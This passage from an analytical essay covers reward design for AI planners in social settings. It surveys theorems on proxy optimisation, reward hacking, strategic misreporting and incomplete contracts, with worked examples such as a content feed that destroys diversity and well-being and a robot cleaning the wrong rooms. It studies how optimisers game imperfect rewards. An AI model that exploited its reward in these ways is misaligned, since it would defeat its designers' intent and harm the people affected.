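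Even when designers know which variable matters, they may not be able to measure it well. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) uses psychological research to design a reward for social robots based on the emotions in people's faces and voices. On 437 video clips, the reward's scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with human ratings of how desirable each scene was, and it often misclassified excitement as fear or anger.

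Experts are much less able to predict strategies that nobody has used yet. Professionals drafted the historical rules in SocioHack, and people still found loopholes. A planner and its participants can try thousands of combinations that an expert would never think to ask about. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that reward design assumes a stable environment that matches the real one. Participants break that assumption when they adapt to a mechanism. Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement about weights either. The human referees in Democratic AI were trained for the job but won fewer votes than the planner.

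### Limits, reviews and revisions

Supporters of co-design can reply that experts can set hard limits, review what the planner does and revise the objective when something goes wrong, so they don't have to foresee everything.

The evidence that hard limits work is fairly good. In the kidney study, no set of public preferences, however harsh, could reduce the number of transplants on a given day. But a limit protects only what it covers, and in the experiment that fixed the number of rewards on each of two options, a planner could still steer people by timing those rewards.

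Review also works for problems that somebody thinks to check for. Knox and colleagues found seven dangerous rewards by comparing two simple trips, without training any cars. Finding the right situations to check is harder. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for situations likely to expose a bad driving reward. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward caused a crash. A reviewer might well have skipped it, since a standard measure rated some of the most useful situations as easy. The search helped designers find better rewards faster, but the designers were simulated and answered according to a known correct reward. Judging by the kidney surveys, real reviewers would be less consistent.

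Revising the objective has the weakest support. The participants in Booth's study revised their rewards freely, and many ended up with worse ones. Facebook revised its score for years, but was reluctant to make changes that lowered the score. Knox and colleagues accept revisions when designers have learned something new about what they want by observing the system, but not when the revisions merely make one algorithm perform better. Like Facebook, designers need a separate measure of success to tell the difference. They should also test each revision with an algorithm and participants they did not use for tuning.

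Even then, participants will look for ways around the new version. None of these studies followed experts through several revisions of a trained planner while real participants tried to game it, so how well this would work is unknown.

### Expertise and consent

Experts can say what a policy is likely to do to people, but they can't agree to it on those people's behalf. A self-driving car's manufacturer employs the engineers and its passengers pay for the trip, while pedestrians bear part of the risk without buying anything. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect in money, using figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to preventing one death in 2020. This would make the weights easier to compare and criticise, but wouldn't give pedestrians any say in them. Hospitals also have interests in how kidney exchanges are designed. Freedman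 and colleagues report that existing US priorities depend partly on which hospital registered a patient-donor pair, so hospitals are unlikely to be neutral about those priorities.

At 412 Food Rescue, the people who ate the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them because, as Lee and colleagues explain, the charity had no contact details for these people and most of them did not know how the food reached them. The researchers planned to include them later. Participation also takes time, which poorer people may not have. Eight of the 23 participants missed later stages because their schedules or jobs changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people tire of repeated consultation if it produces no results.

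Most of those who did take part came to trust the algorithm, though not always for reasons that would protect anyone. One donor thought it was fair because he had got to know the researchers. A volunteer also called it fair, but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

People can also contribute to a system without controlling it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines models from many contributors and mentions WeBuildAI's voting as one way to govern such a system, but the paper's own version was assembled and run centrally. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects described as participatory have no shared principles, so the label alone is little evidence of who can change or stop a system.

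A hard limit can still protect people who have no vote. Over the five months of data, 103 of the 380 eligible food organisations received nothing, although some had joined only recently. The co-designed algorithm spread donations more evenly but still gave some organisations nothing. The charity could require that every organisation able to accept food be offered a delivery within a fixed number of weeks, whatever the models' votes. It would still have to ask the clients whether they could use the food.

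## What theory says a reward function can and cannot rule out

The food charity's algorithm ignored how quickly an organisation could hand out its food, and most of the rewards in the earlier cases also left out something participants cared about or got it wrong. Several theorems describe how much harm such mistakes can do. Others concern participants who know things the planner doesn't, and apply even if the planner's reward is perfect.

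### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when designers reward only some of the things that matter. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes. True utility rises whenever any attribute rises, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The designers write a proxy for true utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes that proxy.

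One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes, whose true utility is the sum of all four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values, the feed develops like this:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
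|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

The feed continues past the best possible state because its proxy score is still rising. The damage stops at 14.1 only because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not free any more resources.

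Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below any chosen level of utility. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any proxy that omits this attribute will then eventually push true utility below that level, whatever method the system uses.

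The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, whose sum is true utility. The limit on resources is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, the result depends on how low beauty can go:

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility |
|---|---|---|
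| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

In the last two rows, the system gives up a lot of beauty for less than 0.1 of extra happiness. Neth points out that in the first row, where beauty can't fall below zero, the theorem doesn't guarantee harm. A world that starts with 2 of each attribute improves slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The theorem also doesn't apply to measures of utility that have a worst possible value, such as the welfare scores between 0 and 1 that GTAlign used.

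Neth therefore proposes a different condition, which is that an omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave the world worse than it started. It holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, for a total of 6, because no state without beauty has a total above 4.25. The result concerns the long run, so designers can't use it to predict when things will start to get worse.

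In this model, a hard limit protects people by raising the lowest value an omitted attribute can take. Requiring Democratic AI's planner to repay every contribution in full would protect the head player this way. The model has no participants who can respond, so it leaves out the head player's other protection, the freedom to stop contributing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest two remedies. The system could keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, so that a gain on a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. Or the designers could keep changing the proxy to reward whichever attributes currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Under the model's assumptions, combining the two reaches the best state. But Neth objects that designers use proxies because they can't measure everything, and both remedies require them to measure or control the attributes they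 left out. He suggests a less ambitious remedy, to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether people are better or worse off.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

A composite reward can include every attribute people value and still fail if it trades them off badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with every such attribute. Optimising one of these proxies leads to the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that if any state on the frontier is bad, some proxy of this kind leads to it. For example, a restaurant's AI that optimises for both meals served and customer satisfaction could serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer unsatisfied.

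The three sets of rules for Ana, Ben and Caro in the first section are all on such a frontier, because switching from any one to another makes someone worse off. If the product of their payoffs is the right measure of welfare, a planner rewarded for the sum would choose a set with half the welfare of the best one. Including everyone's payoff in the reward rules out pure waste, which the trust game's FAIR reward did not.

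A reward can pass a test covering many situations and still favor a disastrous one. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A reward that is right about three settings but rates the crash highest would pass any test that allows one error in four. They also proved that when states vary continuously, every test that allows any error, however small, lets through some disastrous proxy reward. They construct this proxy by adding a very narrow spike of reward at the worst state. They acknowledge that such a proxy is unnatural, and the proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

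### Rewards that never point the wrong way

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. A proxy that scores every policy equally is trivially unhackable but useless. One that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is also unhackable, but its designers have in effect written down the true reward.

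They looked for proxies between these extremes and found that there are none if the system can use any stochastic policy, which is a policy that chooses its actions with probabilities. Take a cleaning robot in a house where three rooms are equally worth cleaning, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because the one ignored room is never worth more than a room that counts. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable:

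| Policy | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic half the time | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Always clean the kitchen | 0 | **1** |

The proof relies on both expected rewards being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Each expected reward is the sum of the rewards for those actions, weighted by these frequencies. If two linear functions rank policies even slightly differently, some small change to the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. So if the right weight on equality is 0.5 and a planner's reward uses 0.49, the reward is generally hackable, although the loss might be tiny. Considering only policies close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because the same argument applies to small changes among them.

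The theorem assumes a fixed environment with a finite number of situations. Garrido-Merchán explains that a learner among other agents faces such an environment only while those agents do not change their behaviour. The theorem therefore applies to a planner whose participants have stopped learning. If they keep adapting, further problems arise.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the planner has only a finite list of policies, there is a useful unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. This restriction rules out choosing freely at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in the proof. The result fails in the rare case where the frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line.

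Designers could compare every option on a short list, such as three tax schedules. But the AI Economist's planner had 21 possible rates for each of seven brackets, which makes about 1.8 billion schedules for a single year. It also learned probabilities, so its set of policies was infinite.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the policies or limit the optimisation. One way to limit optimisation is to stop it early, which would have helped the content feed. Another is to use a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the few highest-scoring options. Suppose one of 1,000 tax schedules scores highest because of an error in the reward. A planner that maximises the reward would always choose it, but a planner that picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring schedules would choose it only 1% of the time. But the second planner would also usually miss the best schedule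 when the reward is right.

### The right reward in the wrong simulation

A planner with the right reward can still go wrong if its simulated participants behave unlike real ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulation exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when the planner has a large set of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulation ranks every policy correctly or ranks them all equally. Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies guarantees that a safe and useful reward exists, but it doesn't guarantee the same for simulations.

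Democratic AI's second planner is an example of this, because its simulated players kept contributing under rules that made real head players stop. Better welfare terms would not have corrected that prediction. The paper offers a partial remedy for designers who can tolerate small mistakes in the ranking. They can calculate how far ahead a planner may look before errors in the simulation add up to larger ranking mistakes.

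### What a rule can do with private information

A better reward or simulation would help in all these cases. Two theorems from economics set a different kind of limit, because they apply to every rule that depends on what people choose to reveal.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose a single outcome from people's rankings. The theorem assumes that there are at least three outcomes, each of which can win under some set of rankings, that people may hold any ranking, and that the rule uses no randomness. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

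Suppose five people vote on a low, medium or high tax, and ties go to the lower rate. Two vote for low, two for high and one for medium, so low wins the tie. If the medium voter prefers high to low, they can get a better result by voting for high. The designers could replace this rule with a planner that maximises a carefully weighted welfare function, but the planner would still turn people's reports into outcomes. Unless it became a dictatorship, somebody could gain by lying in some situation.

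The theorem's assumptions show where designers can escape it:

- **Two outcomes.** Majority voting is truthful when there are only two options, as in Democratic AI's elections.
- **Chance.** Drawing one person's ballot at random is also truthful, although it may ignore everyone else.
- **Restricted preferences.** If each person has an ideal tax rate and prefers rates closer to it, choosing the middle of the reported ideals is truthful.
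- **Payments.** Everyone prefers to pay less, so once outcomes include payments, many of the rankings that the theorem allows can't occur. Payments like those in a second-price auction can then make honesty the best policy.

When preferences are restricted, the choice between two objectives that both seem reasonable can determine whether people gain by lying. Suppose three people's ideal tax rates are 10%, 30% and 60%. A planner that minimises the sum of squared distances from the reported ideals chooses their average, 33.3%. The third person can report 100% and raise the rate to 46.7%, which is closer to their own ideal. A planner that minimises the sum of the distances themselves chooses the middle value, 30%, and none of the three can bring the rate closer to their own ideal by lying.

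The theorem also requires honesty to be the best choice whatever other people do, whereas Maskin's rule for choosing a fuel requires only a Nash equilibrium between two consumers who both know which fuel is right.

Payments have a limit of their own. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a seller with one item and one possible buyer, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges, so either person might value the item more. Both care only about their expected gain. The theorem proves that no procedure can have all of these properties:

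1. The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
2. Each person does best by being honest if the other is honest.
3. Nobody expects to lose by taking part.
4. The procedure needs no outside money.

Haggling doesn't avoid the problem, because a procedure could ask for honest values and then do each person's haggling for them.

For example, suppose the item is worth 80 to the buyer and 50 to the seller. If they trade at the midpoint of their reports, honest reports give a price of 65, but the buyer can lower it to 55 by reporting 60. If the seller also exaggerates and reports 70, the sale falls through and they lose a joint gain of 30. A procedure could instead charge the buyer the seller's report, 50, and pay the seller the buyer's report, 80. Neither could then improve their price by lying, but someone else would have to cover the difference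 of 30.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best compromise when each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The item is sold only if the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller does, and the two get about 84% of the gains that perfect trade would produce. No welfare reward can train a planner to do better without giving up one of the other three properties. If a planner scores higher in a simulation, the designers should check whether it is using a subsidy or forcing people to take part at a loss.

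### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare rewards to contracts, which also can't specify what should happen in every event. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some reasons why contracts are incomplete: drafters make mistakes, some promises are hard to enforce, and working out every clause costs too much. Reward designers also make mistakes, struggle to measure some values and have limited time.

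Contracts still work fairly well because people look beyond the wording. A moving company's contract may mention only delivering boxes by noon, but the movers will walk around a vase in the hall because they know the customer would want this and a court would probably make them pay for breaking it. A planner trained only on the reward for delivering boxes has neither incentive to avoid the vase. The comparison supports giving participants something like a court, with the power to overrule a planner that defeats the purpose of its reward.

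It also suggests caution with strong incentives. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, large bonuses for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed salary may work better. For a planner, the equivalent would be to optimise an incomplete reward less hard.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

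Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, instead of as the final word. The robot considers many candidates for the true reward and judges each one with

probability of the written reward, given the candidate ∝ e^(β × V)

V is how well the robot behaves in the training environment when it follows the written reward, as scored by the candidate, and β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. A candidate becomes more plausible if a competent designer with that goal would have written this reward for that environment.

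In their example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target over dirt and grass and forgets that it might meet lava. The training environment has no lava, so candidates that differ only on lava are equally plausible. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the robot can take a short route through lava or a longer one around it:

| Route | If lava is worth 0 | If it is worth 2 | If it is worth −10 | Worst case |
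|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava, 5 steps | −5 | −3 | −15 | −15 |
| Around lava, 8 steps | −8 | −8 | −8 | **−8** |

A robot that takes the written reward literally treats lava as worth 0 and drives through it, while a cautious robot compares the worst cases and goes around. In simulations on small maps, cautious robots entered lava much less often than literal ones. The problem was harder when software first labelled each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

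The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The method also fails if none of the robot's candidate rewards is close to the true one. It assumes that designers make simple, independent mistakes, but many people who designed rewards by trial and error overfitted them to one training method.

Strategic participants are a further problem because they can exploit a planner without creating a situation that looks new. When the AI Economist's agents alternated between high and low incomes, each year's income could look ordinary on its own, so a planner that was cautious only about unfamiliar incomes would have missed the pattern. A cautious planner also needs a default to fall back on, and if the default is an existing tax schedule, it may already treat some people badly.

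### How much the worst case matters

Most of these theorems prove only that something can go wrong, so supporters of objective engineering can rightly reply that designers don't need an unhackable reward to remove a known harm. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation, although the remaining score was surely still hackable.

Adding components can also help a great deal before the reward is complete. In the content feed example, optimisation drives every unrewarded attribute to zero, so true utility ends up like this:

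| Attributes rewarded | True utility at the end | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | +1.3 |
| 4 | **20** | **+4** |

A reward that includes only three of four attributes can still leave users better off than they were at the start, depending on how low the fourth can fall. In Neth's example, leaving out a single attribute is disastrous if it can fall to −100.

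Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if the robot could leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change instead, because doing so would earn less reward but better serve human values. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover this. The researchers also note that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

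Other researchers use a weaker and more practical standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which counts a reasonable proxy as hackable only if optimising it leads to a worse result than a chosen reference policy. The paper proves that, under its conditions, rewards repaired with its feedback method are not hackable in this sense. For a tax planner, the reference might be the current tax system. Such a guarantee would be useful, but it would apply to total welfare, so some taxpayers could still end up worse off.

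The answer is less convincing when participants look for weaknesses. A taxpayer or bidder who profits from a rare error has a reason to search for it, whereas a robot may never encounter it. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't establish how often people can gain by lying, so a voting rule that people can game may still work well. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result is harder to dismiss because the loss of about 16% in their example is an average over all possible buyers and sellers.

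### Guarantees for learned payments

Recent theory also includes positive results, in which a planner learns payments that lead to good outcomes. One of the clearest is in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), which studies a principal, such as an insurer, that pays one agent to choose some actions over others. Welfare is the sum of the principal's and the agent's rewards, so payments between them cancel out.

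Its method has two phases, estimating the smallest payments that work and then steering the agent with them. Suppose a factory can work fast or take a slower, cleaner route:

| | Factory before payment | Principal before payment | Total | Payment needed | Factory after payment | Principal after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Clean | 2 | 3 | **5** | 3 | 5 | 0 |

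The payment raises total welfare from 1 to 5, but the principal gets the entire gain. The factory is no worse off, but the welfare guarantee doesn't give it any share of the benefit.

Regret here is the total welfare lost over T rounds of learning, compared with the best possible policy. The paper proves that regret grows more slowly than T. If it grew like T^0.8, for example, the average loss per round would be proportional to T^−0.2 and would fall by about three quarters between 1,000 rounds and 1 million. But participants still bear the losses while the principal learns, and they may not stay long enough to benefit.

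The proof assumes that every situation comes up often enough for the principal to learn about it, and that the agent learns to pursue its own reward reasonably well under whatever payments it receives. The theorem doesn't cover an important kind of gaming, in which an agent refuses acceptable offers throughout the first phase so that the principal overestimates how much it needs to pay. Such an agent would give up too much reward early on to satisfy the second assumption.

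The paper's review of related work suggests that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without any restriction on how agents respond, a principal's regret must grow in proportion to T, so its average loss never disappears. The review also cites Tłuczek and colleagues (2025), who added fairness constraints for different types of agents and still proved that regret grows more slowly than T.

A regret guarantee protects participants only if the objective counts their welfare. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) proved a regret guarantee for a principal that sees an agent's actions but not its rewards, while the agent is still learning what it prefers. They assume that the agent doesn't try to work out how the principal learns. The guarantee covers the principal's own reward after payments. They suggest applying this to programs that pay patients to take their medicine.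 The guarantee would then cover the healthcare provider's results, and a patient's side effects would matter only if they changed what the patient did.
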